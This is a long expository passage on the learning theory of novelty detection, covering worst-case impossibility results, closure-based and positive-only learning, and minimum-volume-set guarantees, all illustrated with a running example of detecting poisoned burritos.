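Suppose the detector can tell apart N kinds of burrito, and kind i has probability pᵢ > 0 under P. The designer chooses a probability rᵢ of rejecting each kind. The false rejection rate, Σ pᵢrᵢ, must be at most α. The opponent sees P and all the rᵢ, then chooses probabilities qᵢ for the strange burritos. The detector rejects a share Σ qᵢrᵢ of them, so β = 1 − Σ qᵢrᵢ.

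The opponent maximizes β by making only the kind of instance with the lowest rejection probability, r_min, which gives β = 1 − r_min. No other choice does better, because a weighted average of the rᵢ cannot be lower than the smallest of them. The false rejection rate is also a weighted average of the rᵢ, so r_min is at most α. The opponent can therefore always make β at least 1 − α.

The result is worse for a deterministic detector, which always treats the same kind in the same way. Each rᵢ is either 0 or 1, and they cannot all be 1, since the detector would then reject every normal burrito. It therefore accepts every burrito of at least one kind, and if the opponent makes only that kind, β is 100%. Suppose a kitchen's normal burritos are 50% bean, 30% chicken, 16% pork and 4% pineapple. With α = 5%, a deterministic detector that sees only the filling can reject only pineapple, so it accepts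 every bean burrito the opponent poisons.

A randomized detector can do slightly better by rejecting every kind of burrito with probability α. It then rejects a share α of the strange burritos whatever the opponent does, so β is exactly 1 − α, and no detector can guarantee a lower β. With α = 5%, the designer's best guarantee is a β of 95%, achieved by rejecting one burrito in twenty at random.

El-Yaniv and Nisenson compare this to investing. The designer has a budget of α, and rejecting all burritos of kind i costs pᵢ and pays qᵢ. A designer who knew the payoffs would buy the kinds with the highest return, qᵢ/pᵢ, first, which is the Neyman–Pearson rule. Here the opponent sets the payoffs after the designer has bought. Buying the same fraction of every kind guarantees a payoff of α, the amount spent, and no other strategy guarantees as much.

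A designer who cares more about poison than about waste could start by bounding β instead. To guarantee that β is at most 5% for every Q, the detector must reject every kind of burrito with probability at least 95%, so it also rejects at least 95% of normal burritos.

Collecting more normal examples cannot improve these guarantees. More examples give a better estimate of P and a more accurate threshold, but the designer in this game already knows P perfectly and still has no information about Q.

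### Strange instances with the same scores as normal ones

An opponent who makes only bean burritos exploits one particular threshold, but Zhang and colleagues prove that some strange sources defeat a given score at every threshold, so moving the threshold doesn't help against them. Their Proposition 1 applies to any score computed from a single instance, even with perfect knowledge of P, as long as the score doesn't almost always determine the instance. For any such score, there is a distribution Q, different from P, on which the detector does no better than random guessing. If the detector rejects 5% of normal instances, it also rejects 5% of the strange ones, and if the designer lowers the threshold until it rejects 30% of normal instances, it rejects 30% of the strange ones.

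The proof uses the fact that a score reduces everything about an instance to one number:

1. Group the instances by score.
2. In some of these groups, choose a part A that has some of the group's probability under P but not all of it.
3. Construct Q by making the instances in A rarer and the others in the same group more common, keeping the total probability of each group the same.

Q now differs from P, but the score has the same distribution under both, so any rule that uses only the score rejects the same share of instances from each.

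For example, suppose that ten recipes are equally common among normal burritos, and the score is the negative logarithm of a recipe's probability among normal burritos, so all ten get the same score. If a strange source makes one of the ten recipes ten times as often, never makes the other nine, and makes all other recipes at their normal rates, its scores have the same distribution as those of normal burritos. The ten recipes belong to a *level set*, a set of instances on which a function has the same value, and the strange source moves all of their probability onto one recipe.

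Zhang and colleagues illustrate the same idea with a two-dimensional Gaussian. Suppose the detector measures weight and saltiness, each in standard deviations from its mean, and that the two are independent among normal burritos. The density depends only on the distance from the average burrito, so its level sets are circles. With α = 5%, the detector rejects burritos more than 2.45 units from the center. Strange burritos can be constructed by moving each normal burrito along its circle to the diagonal line where weight and saltiness are equal. They all lie on this line, where a normal burrito has probability zero of falling. Since their distances from the center haven't changed, the detector still accepts 95% of them.

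A detector designed for this source could catch every strange burrito, with no false rejections, by rejecting only burritos on the line. But it would accept everything else, so a different source would defeat it. The strange source in the proposition depends on the score, so the same source may not defeat every score.

Some strange sources are hard to detect even when the designer knows their distribution. In another example from the paper, a strange burrito's weight and saltiness are always both above average or both below it, but the distances from the center are again unchanged. Such burritos are twice as common in the strange source as among normal burritos. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, even the best detector with α = 5% catches only 10% of the strange burritos.

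### Rejecting whatever is rare

Many detectors reject instances that have a low probability density under P. This rule depends not only on the data but also on an assumption about how to describe the instances. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that infinitely many regions contain 95% of normal instances, and that choosing the densest one gives different answers in different units of measurement.

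Suppose the kitchen records each burrito's weight as a percentile among normal burritos instead of in grams. A weight of 300 grams becomes 50, and 340 grams becomes 97.7. This loses no information, because each percentile corresponds to exactly one weight. But normal burritos are spread evenly across the percentiles, so the density is the same everywhere. A density score therefore cannot distinguish a 300-gram burrito from a 400-gram one. Le Lan and Dinh show that other invertible changes of units can reverse the ranking, giving the rarest instances the highest density. Grams may well be the right unit for spotting bad burritos, but a designer who chooses them for that reason is using knowledge about strange burritos that the normal examples do not contain.

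In high dimensions, even the most probable instance can seem strange. Suppose a burrito has 100 independent features, each present with probability 75%. The most probable combination is all 100 features, but only about three in ten trillion burritos have it. Nearly all burritos have around 75 features. Some researchers therefore propose accepting only instances from the *typical set*, which here means burritos with close to 75 features. Zhang and colleagues call this choice arbitrary. Replacing one typical burrito with the one that has all 100 features would keep the accepted set the same size and make it slightly more probable.

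### Objections to the impossibility results

The opponent in the game is a way of describing what a guarantee must cover, so the argument doesn't require a real adversary who studies the detector. A limit on β that holds for every Q must hold for the worst one, whether that Q comes from a poisoner or a broken refrigerator. El-Yaniv and Nisenson note that restricting what the opponent knows does not improve the best possible guarantee. An opponent who knows nothing about the detector can still copy the normal distribution, which makes β at least 1 − α.

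Imitation is also a realistic threat. El-Yaniv and Nisenson describe an intruder who watches a legitimate user of a computer system and then copies the user's most common behavior, which may make the intruder look more normal than the user does. In other settings, a designer may reasonably rule out such sources and can then get a better guarantee, but doing so is an assumption about Q. Some researchers state such assumptions openly. Bashari and colleagues, for instance, assume that strange instances tend to score high, and they expect this to hold if the detector is fairly accurate and the strange source is not adversarial.

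A more serious objection is that real strange instances may never coincide with normal ones. The unrestricted game allows poisoned burritos identical to good ones in everything the detector measures, and no detector could separate those reliably. Zhang and colleagues themselves find such overlap implausible for common image data sets. Nobody would expect to find a photograph of a house number in a collection of animals and vehicles, however large. If there is no overlap and the designer knows P exactly, the detector can reject everything that has zero density under P and make no errors of either kind.

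Zhang and colleagues describe the absence of overlap between normal and strange instances as an untestable assumption. Whether the two overlap also depends on what the detector measures, since a poisoned burrito can have a normal weight. A designer with a finite set of examples does not know exactly where the density of normal instances is zero. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that a lack of overlap does not by itself make detection learnable from normal examples.

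A tiny error in estimating P can reverse a density score's ranking of normal and strange instances. Zhang and colleagues imagine a million equally likely normal instances and 100 strange ones that never occur normally. Suppose a model of P wrongly assigns 0.01% of the total probability to the strange instances and the rest to the normal ones, dividing each share equally. Each strange instance then has a probability of one in a million, slightly more than any normal instance has. The model still generates normal instances 99.99% of the time, and its average log-likelihood on normal data, a standard measure of fit, falls by only 0.0001. But a density score based on this model ranks all 100 strange instances as more normal than every normal one.

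The last objection, that novelty detectors often work, is true and consistent with these proofs. The proofs rule out a limit on β below 1 − α that holds for every possible strange source. They don't show that a particular detector performs badly on a particular source, and the ordinary weight detector catches every 500-gram burrito. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may succeed because real data and benchmarks have certain good properties. If so, a measured β is evidence about other sources only to the extent that they share those properties. A tester who finds that the weight detector accepts none of the 500-gram burritos learns nothing about how it treats the forger's 300-gram burritos, practically all of which it accepts.

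## Guarantees when the possible shapes of the normal region are restricted

Normal examples alone cannot limit β against every possible strange source, because some sources produce instances just like the normal ones. A designer who knows something about the shape of the normal region can rule such sources out. Suppose the designer knows that a burrito is good exactly when its weight and saltiness each lie within some range, but doesn't know the ranges. On a chart of weight against saltiness, the good burritos then fill an upright rectangle. This is enough to build a detector with a guaranteed β of zero, though it leaves open how many good burritos the detector rejects.

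A strange instance here means any instance outside the concept, whatever its source. If another kitchen makes a burrito that falls inside the rectangle, that burrito is good, so accepting it is not an error.

### Accepting only what every possible concept includes

The designer starts with a *family* of concepts, one of which is the true one. In the example, the family consists of all upright rectangles. The examples rule out every concept that omits any of them, and the remaining concepts form the *version space*. The *closure* of the examples is the set of instances that every concept in the version space includes:

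closure(S) = ⋂ {h ∈ H : S ⊆ h},

where H is the family, S is the set of examples and ⋂ stands for the intersection. The *closure algorithm* accepts an instance if it lies in the closure and otherwise rejects it.

The detector never accepts a strange instance. Every training example is normal, so the true concept includes all of them and therefore belongs to the version space. The detector accepts only instances in the closure, and these belong to every concept in the version space, including the true concept.

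This proof doesn't use probability. It applies to each instance separately, so β is zero for every source of strange instances, including an opponent who has studied the detector. It also applies to any set of good examples, so the guarantee needs no δ and no exchangeability. If all the example burritos were radioactive, as in Armstrong's thought experiment, and radiation were one of the measurements, the closure algorithm might reject every later burrito, but it still wouldn't accept a bad one.

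Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues (2026) point out in *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* that no rule with the same certainty can accept more than the closure. If an instance lies outside the closure, at least one concept in the version space excludes it, and the examples cannot rule out that concept.

### The bounding box

For upright rectangles, the closure of the examples is their bounding box, the smallest upright rectangle that contains them all. If the examples range from 251 to 348 grams in weight and from 1.1% to 1.9% in salt content, the detector accepts exactly the burritos within both ranges. It rejects a 349-gram burrito even if that burrito is good.

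The false rejection rate is the share of good burritos that fall inside the true rectangle but outside the box. Learning theorists usually write ε for the limit on this share. It plays the role of α, except that the designer cannot set it by moving a threshold and has to collect enough examples instead. The number comes from a standard argument:

1. Along the inside of each edge of the true rectangle, mark the thinnest strip that contains at least a share ε/4 of good burritos.
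2. If every strip contains an example, the box reaches into all four strips. The part of each strip beyond the box then holds less than ε/4 of the good burritos, so the detector rejects less than ε in total.
3. One example misses a given strip with probability at most 1 − ε/4, so n independent examples all miss it with probability at most (1 − ε/4)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−nε/4).
4. The probability that the examples miss any of the four strips is therefore at most 4e^(−nε/4).

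Requiring this to be at most δ gives

n ≥ (4/ε) ln(4/δ).

For ε = δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 350.6, so the designer needs 351 examples. A conformal threshold needs only 59 calibration examples for the same limit on false rejections, but it does not limit β.

Exchangeability gives a simpler limit on the average false rejection rate. A new good burrito falls outside the bounding box of the n examples only if it is the lightest, heaviest, least salty or saltiest of all n + 1. At most four burritos can be extreme in these ways, and the new one is as likely as any other to be among them. The average rate is therefore at most 4/(n + 1), which is 5% for 79 examples and about 1.1% for 351.

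With k measurements, the box has 2k sides and the formula becomes n ≥ (2k/ε) ln(2k/δ). At the same ε and δ, 10 measurements require 2,397 examples and 100 require 33,177. These figures hold for every possible distribution of good burritos, so a particular kitchen may need far fewer. The designer can find out by testing the box on new good burritos. If it accepts 59 out of 59, the designer can be 95% confident that it rejects no more than 5% of good burritos.

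### Which families can be learned from good examples alone

The closure algorithm has a β of zero for every family that contains the true concept, but for some families it also rejects nearly every good burrito. Learning theorists have studied which families avoid this excessive rejection since the 1980s. Leslie Valiant's 1984 paper, which founded the field, gave the learner only positive examples and allowed no false acceptances, although the learner could also ask whether particular instances belonged to the concept. Valiant remarked that it might be reasonable to discuss how the attributes of elephants are distributed, but preferable not to discuss the distribution for non-elephants.

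B. K. Natarajan studied a version without questions in 1987. In the form that Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*, use, an unknown distribution D produces both good and strange instances, but the learner sees only examples from the good part. A family is *learnable from positive examples only* if some learner and some number of examples n(ε, δ) meet the following condition for every D and every true concept ℓ in the family. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's output h satisfies

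D(h and ℓ disagree) ≤ ε.

This total counts both kinds of error, each weighted by how often it occurs. Because D can be anything, the learner has to cope with every strange source outside the true concept. (Natarajan's own theorem covers learners that may make no false acceptances at all.)

The guarantees depend on how flexible the family of concepts is. A family *shatters* a set of instances if, for every way of dividing the set in two, some concept in the family includes exactly the first part and excludes the second. The *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that the family shatters, or infinity if there is no largest. Upright rectangles have VC dimension 4. They shatter four points arranged as a diamond, but no set of five, because a rectangle that includes the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest points must include all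 the others.

Rectangles are also *intersection-closed*, meaning that when rectangles overlap, their intersection is also a rectangle. For such families, a finite VC dimension is enough for the closure algorithm to learn. Hanneke's *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) proves that the algorithm then achieves the best possible error up to a constant factor. *PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025) states the result in terms of the number of examples required, which grows in proportion to (d + log(1/δ))/ε, where d is the VC dimension.

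For other families, finite VC dimension is not enough. Suppose the designer knows only that at most one recipe is bad. The family then contains the concept "every recipe is good" and, for each recipe, the concept "every recipe except this one". Its VC dimension is 1, because no concept excludes two recipes. But any recipe missing from the examples might be the bad one, so the closure contains only the recipes in the examples. If there are a million equally common recipes, the closure from 1,000 examples rejects at least 99.9% of good burritos.

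A family is learnable from positive examples if and only if the class of all intersections of finitely many of its members has finite VC dimension. Ben-David and colleagues credit this result to a 1989 thesis by Mihály Geréb-Graus. For learners that may make no false acceptances, Schweitzer (also spelled Shvaytser), in *A Necessary Condition for Learning from Positive Examples* (1990), and Kivinen, in *Learning Reliably and with One-Sided Error* (1995), completed the characterization and worked out how many examples such learning takes. In the one-bad-recipe family, intersections can exclude any finite set of recipes, so they shatter sets of every size.

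*Half-planes* fail for the same reason. A half-plane is everything on one side of a straight line, such as all burritos whose weight plus some multiple of saltiness stays below a limit. Half-planes have VC dimension 3, but their intersections include every convex polygon. Given any number of points on a circle, a convex polygon can contain any subset of them and exclude the rest, so the intersections have infinite VC dimension.

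To see how this affects a detector, suppose 1,000 recipes are spaced evenly around a circle on the chart of weight and saltiness. In one possible world, all 1,000 are good and equally common. In each of 1,000 other worlds, a straight line cuts off a different bad recipe, the other 999 are good and equally common, and the strange source makes only the bad one. A learner with 100 examples cannot distinguish the all-good world from one in which a recipe missing from its examples is bad. If its average β is at most 5% in each world with a bad recipe, then in the all-good world it must reject any given recipe missing from its examples at least 95% of the time. A given recipe is missing from the 100 examples with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, so the learner rejects at least 86% of good burritos on average. With more recipes on the circle, this figure approaches 95%, the same as for a detector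 that rejects 95% of all burritos at random.

*Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis, 2025) proves that such failures persist even if the learner knows that at least half of all instances are good. It also shows that every family with finite VC dimension becomes learnable if the data are suitably spread over a reference distribution from which the learner has samples.

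### Asking about burritos that nobody has made

Half-planes become learnable if the designer can ask someone whether a particular burrito would be good. In the two-dimensional version of an algorithm by Hanneke and colleagues, the designer first draws the *convex hull* of the examples, the shape a rubber band stretched around them would take. The designer then extends the two edges that meet at one of the hull's corners to form a wedge, and closes the wedge with a third line so that the resulting triangle contains every example. Finally, the designer asks whether a burrito at each corner of the triangle would be good. If all three would be good, so would every burrito inside the triangle, because a half-plane that contains a triangle's corners contains the whole triangle.

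If the answer for a corner is no, the designer tries the next corner of the hull. The search always succeeds, because the wedge at the hull corner nearest the unknown line opens away from that line and lies entirely on the good side. The final detector is a triangle. Because triangles have limited VC dimension, a moderate number of examples keeps false rejections low.

The answers to these questions add information about which burritos are bad, and they must be correct. Some questions may also be about odd burritos, since the corners of the triangle can lie far outside the range of the examples. Even some simple families can't be learned with a reasonable number of questions. If one of a million recipes is bad, the designer might have to ask about nearly all of them. Hanneke and colleagues use a family of this kind to show that finite VC dimension doesn't guarantee learnability in Valiant's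 model.

### Learners that must choose a concept from the family

The closure of examples under half-planes is a polygon, not a half-plane, which is a problem if the kitchen's sorting machine can store only a single line. Learning theorists call a learner *proper* if it always outputs a member of the family. Requiring this doesn't change which families are learnable from examples of both good and bad burritos, and any concept that fits enough of those examples will do. The choice between consistent concepts matters a great deal when all the examples are good, because a rectangle that fits them all could be as large as the whole chart.

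Natarajan showed that a proper learner with no false acceptances needs a family in which every closure is itself a member. Natarajan also conjectured that the same condition applies to proper learners that may make a few false acceptances. Ben-David and colleagues refuted this with a family of numbered recipes. Either only recipe 1 is good, or only recipe 2 is, or recipes 1 and 2 are both good along with exactly one other:

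{1}, {2}, {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4}, {1, 2, 5}, …

If the examples contain only recipes 1 and 2, the closure is {1, 2}, which is not in the family. A proper learner has to accept a third recipe without knowing which one is good. It can pick one at random from a list of N. It then accepts any particular bad recipe with probability at most 1/N, so β is at most 1/N on average. With N = 1,000, that bound is 0.1%.

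This is weaker than the certainty the closure provides. If the strange source makes only one recipe and the learner happens to pick it, β is 100%. A longer list makes this less likely but not impossible, so the guarantee now needs a δ.

The general condition is *uniform exterior separability*. For every tolerance η, there must be a number M, independent of the examples, such that for any set of examples, one can list M concepts from the family that all include the examples, while each instance outside the closure belongs to at most a fraction η of them. A learner that picks a concept from this list at random accepts any given instance outside the closure with probability at most η. Ben-David and colleagues prove that a family is properly learnable from only positive examples if and only if it meets this condition and has finite VC dimension.

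A proper learner can fail even when the family has only two concepts. Suppose the good recipes are either {0, 1} or {0, 2}, and every example is recipe 0. The closure algorithm accepts only recipe 0, so it never accepts a bad recipe. A proper learner must also accept either recipe 1 or recipe 2, and it cannot tell from the examples which of them is bad. Even if it chooses at random, it accepts one of the two with probability at least 1/2, and the strange source may produce that recipe.

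In the family of numbered recipes, the learner can avoid choosing at random by counting how often recipe 1 appears among the examples and accepting the recipe with that number. The count varies enough from one set of examples to another to replace the random choice. But Ben-David and colleagues also construct a family that a randomized proper learner can learn but no deterministic proper learner can.

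### Answering only when all consistent concepts agree

When the closure algorithm rejects a burrito, at least one concept in the version space excludes it, but this doesn't mean that the burrito is bad. If the concepts are rectangles and all the examples are good, at least one concept also includes the burrito, because some rectangle is always large enough to contain both it and the examples. The detector therefore has only two possible answers, "good" and "don't know".

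A known bad burrito lets the detector give a third answer. Suppose a burrito that weighs 400 grams and has average saltiness is known to be bad. Any rectangle that contains the normal examples and a 420-gram burrito of the same saltiness would also contain the bad one, so no consistent rectangle contains the 420-gram burrito, and the detector can call it bad with certainty. In general, a *unanimous predictor* answers only when all consistent concepts agree, and otherwise abstains. As long as the true concept is in the family, the predictor never gives a wrong answer, wherever the instances come from. Its drawback is the number of normal instances on which it abstains.

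*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies abstention when instances arrive one at a time and an adversary can insert as many as it likes. The learner may abstain on inserted instances without penalty, but is penalized for every wrong answer and for every abstention on a normal instance. For boxes with k measurements, the algorithm's total penalty over T rounds grows at most in proportion to k√(T log T), however many instances the adversary inserts, so the average penalty per round shrinks toward zero. The paper's algorithms sometimes answer without unanimity in order to learn from a possible mistake. They also receive the correct answer after every round, which a designer with only good examples would not have.

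*Selective Prediction from Agreement* (2026) applies unanimity to neural networks. Its method uses a family of functions that change no faster than a fixed rate with distance from a labeled instance, and it gives an answer only when all these functions agree on it. The method measures distance in the network's internal representation, so the guarantee depends on that representation.

### Separating normal and strange instances by distance

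Assumptions about distance don't require the normal region to be a rectangle or any other particular shape. The weakest is that the distributions of normal and strange instances have disjoint supports, where the *support* of a distribution is roughly the set of instances it can produce.

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that without this assumption, no learner can do well in every case. Suppose good and bad burritos sometimes look identical. The best detector accepts the ambiguous burritos if bad ones are rare and rejects them if bad ones are common. But the learner sees the same good examples in both cases, so it produces the same detector, which must be worse than the best one in at least one of them.

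Fang and colleagues prove that detection is not learnable, even with disjoint supports, if the learner chooses from a family of detectors that meets three conditions: the family has finite VC dimension, for every instance at least one detector rejects it, and there is no limit on how many instances a detector can accept. They prove similar results for detectors that only rank instances by strangeness, with success measured by the probability that a random normal instance ranks as less strange than a random strange one.

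One condition that makes detection possible is that there are only finitely many possible instances and the learner may use nearly any detector on them. For example, a detector of good burritos can accept the recipes it has seen and reject the rest. With K possible recipes and n examples, it rejects at most a share K/(en) of good burritos on average, where e ≈ 2.718. With 20 recipes, 150 examples bring the average below 5%. With a million recipes, this takes about 7.4 million examples in the worst case. If the detector measures burritos so precisely that no two are the same, it rejects every new one.

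Garov and Chaudhuri give a general procedure that extends the closure to assumptions of this kind. The designer lists every pair of normal and strange distributions that might be the real pair, then removes those whose normal distribution could not have produced the examples. The detector accepts an instance only if it lies outside the strange support of every remaining pair. The real pair always remains, so the detector never accepts a strange instance.

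If disjoint supports are the only assumption, this procedure is useless for continuous measurements. A strange source might occupy a tiny gap between any two good burritos, however similar, so the procedure accepts only exact copies of the examples. Garov and Chaudhuri show that if a share π of the incoming instances is strange, no learning rule can guarantee an expected error rate below π(1 − π). With π = 10%, that is 9%, barely better than the 10% from accepting everything. Their proof also refutes a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that finite VC dimension would be enough if some detector in the family makes no errors. The counterexample is the one-bad-recipe family, with points on a line in place of recipes.

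### A fixed gap or a smooth density

A stronger assumption is that every strange instance is more than some known distance τ from every normal one. The detector can then accept everything within τ of an example, and β is zero. Suppose good burritos weigh between 200 and 400 grams and no bad burrito is within 10 grams of a possible good one. This range splits into 20 intervals of 10 grams, and the detector rejects a new good burrito only if no example falls in the same interval. The calculation for 20 recipes therefore applies, and 150 examples are enough to keep average false rejections below 5%.

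The number of examples needed rises steeply with the number of measurements. Ten measurements, each divided into 20 intervals, give about 10 trillion cells, and the same calculation then requires 75 trillion examples. The kitchen needs far fewer examples if good burritos cluster in a few cells, but the designer cannot count on that. A small gap also makes the cells smaller. If a lethal trace of toxin shifts a measurement by only a thousandth of its range, τ has to be below a thousandth of that range.

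Smoothness of the anomaly density can take the place of a gap between the normal and anomalous regions. A density is *Hölder continuous* if it differs between any two points x and y by at most C‖x − y‖^γ, where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between them and C and γ are known constants. If the anomaly density has this property and its support does not overlap that of the normal density, it is zero at every normal example and at most Cr^γ at distance r from one. The detector can therefore accept a small region around each training example with little risk of accepting an anomaly.

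For example, suppose the density of strange weights changes by at most 0.001 per gram for each gram of weight, and the detector accepts weights within 0.25 grams of an example. The strange density is then at most 0.00025 per gram at every weight the detector accepts. The accepted weights cover at most 200 grams, so β is at most 5%. Also keeping average false rejections below 5% takes about 5,900 examples, compared with 150 for the 10-gram gap.

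If the density of normal examples is smooth, it must fall gradually to zero before the strange region begins. Few normal examples then lie near the border, and a detector can estimate the density and reject wherever it is low. A Gaussian density is smooth but doesn't qualify, because it is positive everywhere and leaves no room for a strange source with disjoint support.

Garov and Chaudhuri summarize which assumptions are enough. They distinguish *uniform* learning, where one number of examples works for every distribution of normal examples, from *non-uniform* learning, where the number depends on the distribution, so the designer doesn't know beforehand how many to collect. If β is zero, though, the designer can keep adding examples until the detector accepts enough fresh good burritos, making the test stricter each time to account for the repeated checks.

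| Assumption | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports | Impossible | Impossible |
| Fixed gap τ | Possible | Possible if the normal region has a known maximum size |
| Disjoint supports and a smooth normal or strange density | Possible | Possible if the normal region has a known maximum size |
| Disjoint supports and a convex normal region | Impossible with two or more measurements | Impossible with two or more measurements |
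| Disjoint supports, a convex normal region and a normal distribution with a density | Possible | Impossible with two or more measurements, even if the region has a known maximum size |

"Impossible" means that no learner succeeds for every pair of distributions that fits the assumption.

A region is *convex* if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The natural detector for such a region accepts the convex hull of the examples. Garov and Chaudhuri show that this detector fails when 99% of good burritos lie exactly on a circle and the other 1% lie inside it. The hull of any finite set of examples touches the circle only at the examples, so the detector rejects at least 99% of good burritos. Requiring the distribution to have a density rules this out, because the boundary then has zero probability. But the good burritos could still lie in a very thin ring just inside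 the circle, and the designer needs more examples as the ring gets thinner.

### A poisoned burrito inside the box

All of these guarantees fail if the true concept is not in the family the designer assumed. For example, a burrito that weighs 305 grams and contains 1.5% salt lies well inside the bounding box, so the detector accepts it even if it also contains botulinum toxin. The closure proof does not rule out this error because it requires the true concept to be in the family, and "safe to eat" is not a rectangle on a chart of weight and saltiness.

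If someone poisons burritos from the same kitchen without changing their weight or saltiness, a box based on 351 examples accepts about 99% of them. Collecting more examples pushes this rate, β, toward 100%, because the box can only grow.

The designer could add toxin content as a third measurement. Every good burrito has none, so the box has zero width in that dimension, and the detector rejects any burrito with a measurable amount. This causes no extra false rejections, because new good burritos contain no toxin either. But it works only for substances that the scan can detect.

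The family of shapes can also be wrong when the detector measures everything relevant. Suppose two burrito preservatives are harmless alone but poisonous together. Some examples contain a lot of one, others a lot of the other, and none contains both. The bounding box still includes poisonous burritos with a lot of both, although no example is near them.

A larger family is more likely to contain the true concept but leads to more false rejections, because adding concepts to the family can only add concepts to the version space, and so can only shrink the closure. For example, going from upright rectangles to all convex shapes shrinks the closure from the bounding box to the convex hull. If the family contains every possible set, the closure contains only the examples themselves. The family must be large enough to include the true concept and small enough to learn, and a goal concept may not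 fit any such family.

A designer cannot tell from good examples alone that rectangles are the wrong family of shapes, because any finite set of examples fits inside some rectangle. A known bad burrito inside the box would show the error, but the designer has no bad examples.

The closure algorithm is also more sensitive than a conformal detector to mistakes in the examples. If someone mislabels a single 900-gram burrito as good, the bounding box stretches to 900 grams, and the guarantee of zero false acceptances no longer holds.

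*Reliable Agnostic Learning* (Kalai et al., 2009) drops the assumption that the true concept belongs to the family. It presents one algorithm that avoids false acceptances for concepts built from combinations of yes-or-no features, and another that avoids both kinds of error for half-spaces (half-planes extended to any number of measurements) by sometimes abstaining. Both require the instances to follow certain natural distributions, and the first also needs to query whether particular instances belong to the concept.

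## Guarantees when strange instances are spread over a reference distribution

A designer who knows too little about the shape of the normal region can make an assumption about strange instances instead. Many detectors already contain such an assumption because they accept the smallest region that holds 95% of normal instances. Finding that region requires a choice of how to measure size, and that choice amounts to a guess about where strange instances lie.

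### What "smallest" assumes

To measure size, the designer chooses a *reference distribution* μ in advance. The size of an accepted region A is μ(A), the probability that an instance drawn from μ falls inside A. Scott and Nowak (2006), in *Learning Minimum Volume Sets*, define the *minimum volume set* as the smallest region that holds enough of the normal instances:

A* = arg min {μ(A) : P(A) ≥ 1 − α}.

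Suppose μ spreads burrito weights evenly between 0 and 1,000 grams. Normal weights again follow a Gaussian distribution with a mean of 300 grams and a standard deviation of 20 grams. Three regions that each hold 95% of normal burritos have very different sizes:

| Accepted weights | Normal burritos accepted | Size under μ |
|---|---|---|
| 260.8 to 339.2 grams | 95% | 7.8% |
| Below 332.9 grams | 95% | 33.3% |
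| All except those within 1.25 grams of 300 | 95% | 99.7% |

The first region is the minimum volume set. If strange burritos are equally likely to weigh anything between 0 and 1,000 grams, the last column also gives their false acceptance rate. In general, if the strange distribution Q equals μ, then β = μ(A), and no region that holds 95% of normal instances has a lower β than the minimum volume set. Rejecting whatever is rare is therefore the best rule against this particular Q. Scott and Nowak point out that the minimum volume set is the acceptance region of the most powerful test of P against μ, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

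In *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005) observe that the choice of μ is part of a detector's model of anomalies. Many popular methods, including Gaussian mixtures and nearest-neighbor density estimates, implicitly take μ to be uniform, so the designer chooses only the threshold.

Whether a distribution is uniform depends on how instances are measured, and so does a density score. For the detector that measures weight and saltiness in standard deviations, if μ is uniform over both, the minimum volume set is the disc of radius 2.45 around the average burrito. The kitchen could instead record each burrito's distance and direction from the average, which is the same information. If μ is uniform over distance and direction, the minimum volume set covers distances from 0.11 to 2.50, so the detector rejects the burritos closest to the average. Le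 Lan and Dinh illustrate the effect with a three-dimensional Gaussian and urge designers to state such assumptions openly.

The minimum volume set's size also depends on the range of μ. Extending μ to 10,000 grams leaves the set unchanged but cuts its size under μ from 7.8% to 0.78%. The detector is no better, because the extension only adds extremely heavy burritos that it would have rejected anyway.

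### Finding a small region and measuring it

Because the designer chose μ, they can usually generate as many instances from it as needed. Steinwart and colleagues use these instances to turn novelty detection into ordinary classification. They label the normal examples +1 and the generated instances −1, and train a classifier to separate them. If an error on a normal example has weight 1/(1 + ρ) and an error on a generated one has weight ρ/(1 + ρ), the best classifier accepts exactly those instances where the density of P relative to μ exceeds ρ.

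Practitioners were already training detectors on artificial anomalies, and this result justifies the practice if they generate the anomalies from a suitable μ. It also lets a designer compare two detectors without real strange instances, by measuring this weighted error on fresh samples of normal and generated instances.

Generating artificial instances over the whole range of possible measurements can be wasteful, since nearly all of them will be nothing like a normal example. El-Yaniv and Nisenson divide the space into small cells and generate artificial instances only in cells that contain a normal example. Their detector rejects everything outside those cells.

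The classifier's output can serve as a strangeness score, with a threshold set on calibration examples. The conformal limit on false rejections then holds even if μ is a poor guess, and a poor guess affects only β.

Scott and Nowak give a guarantee for choosing a region directly. Their method picks the smallest region in a family that holds nearly 1 − α of the n normal examples. For a family of K regions, the allowed shortfall is

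φ = √((ln K + ln(2/δ)) / (2n)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen region is no larger than the smallest region in the family that truly contains 1 − α of normal instances, and it contains at least 1 − α − 2φ of them. Suppose the designer divides the range of weights into 20 intervals and may accept any combination of them, so the family contains K = 2²⁰ regions. Keeping 2φ to two percentage points at δ = 0.05 then requires about 88,000 examples. Adding a second measurement, also divided into 20 intervals, creates 400 cells and raises the number needed to about 1.4 million.

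Whatever method produced the region, the designer can estimate its size, μ(A), by drawing instances from μ and counting how many the detector accepts. If it accepts none of 2,995 draws, the designer can be 95% confident that μ(A) is below 0.001. The same limit applies to the false acceptance rate when strange instances follow μ exactly.

### From the reference distribution to other strange sources

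Real strange instances seldom follow μ exactly. But suppose that no set of instances is more than C times as probable under Q as under μ:

Q(S) ≤ C·μ(S) for every set S.

The accepted region A is one of these sets, so

β = Q(A) ≤ C·μ(A).

This is the *transfer bound*. The constant C is at least 1, and it equals 1 only if Q and μ are the same. If both distributions have densities, the smallest valid C is essentially the highest ratio between them.

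For a detector with μ(A) = 0.001, β is at most 1% if C = 10 and at most 5% if C = 50. But if every strange burrito falls inside the accepted region, as when a search keeps only accepted burritos, then Q(A) = 1 and C must be at least 1,000. The bound is then at least 100%, so it does not limit β.

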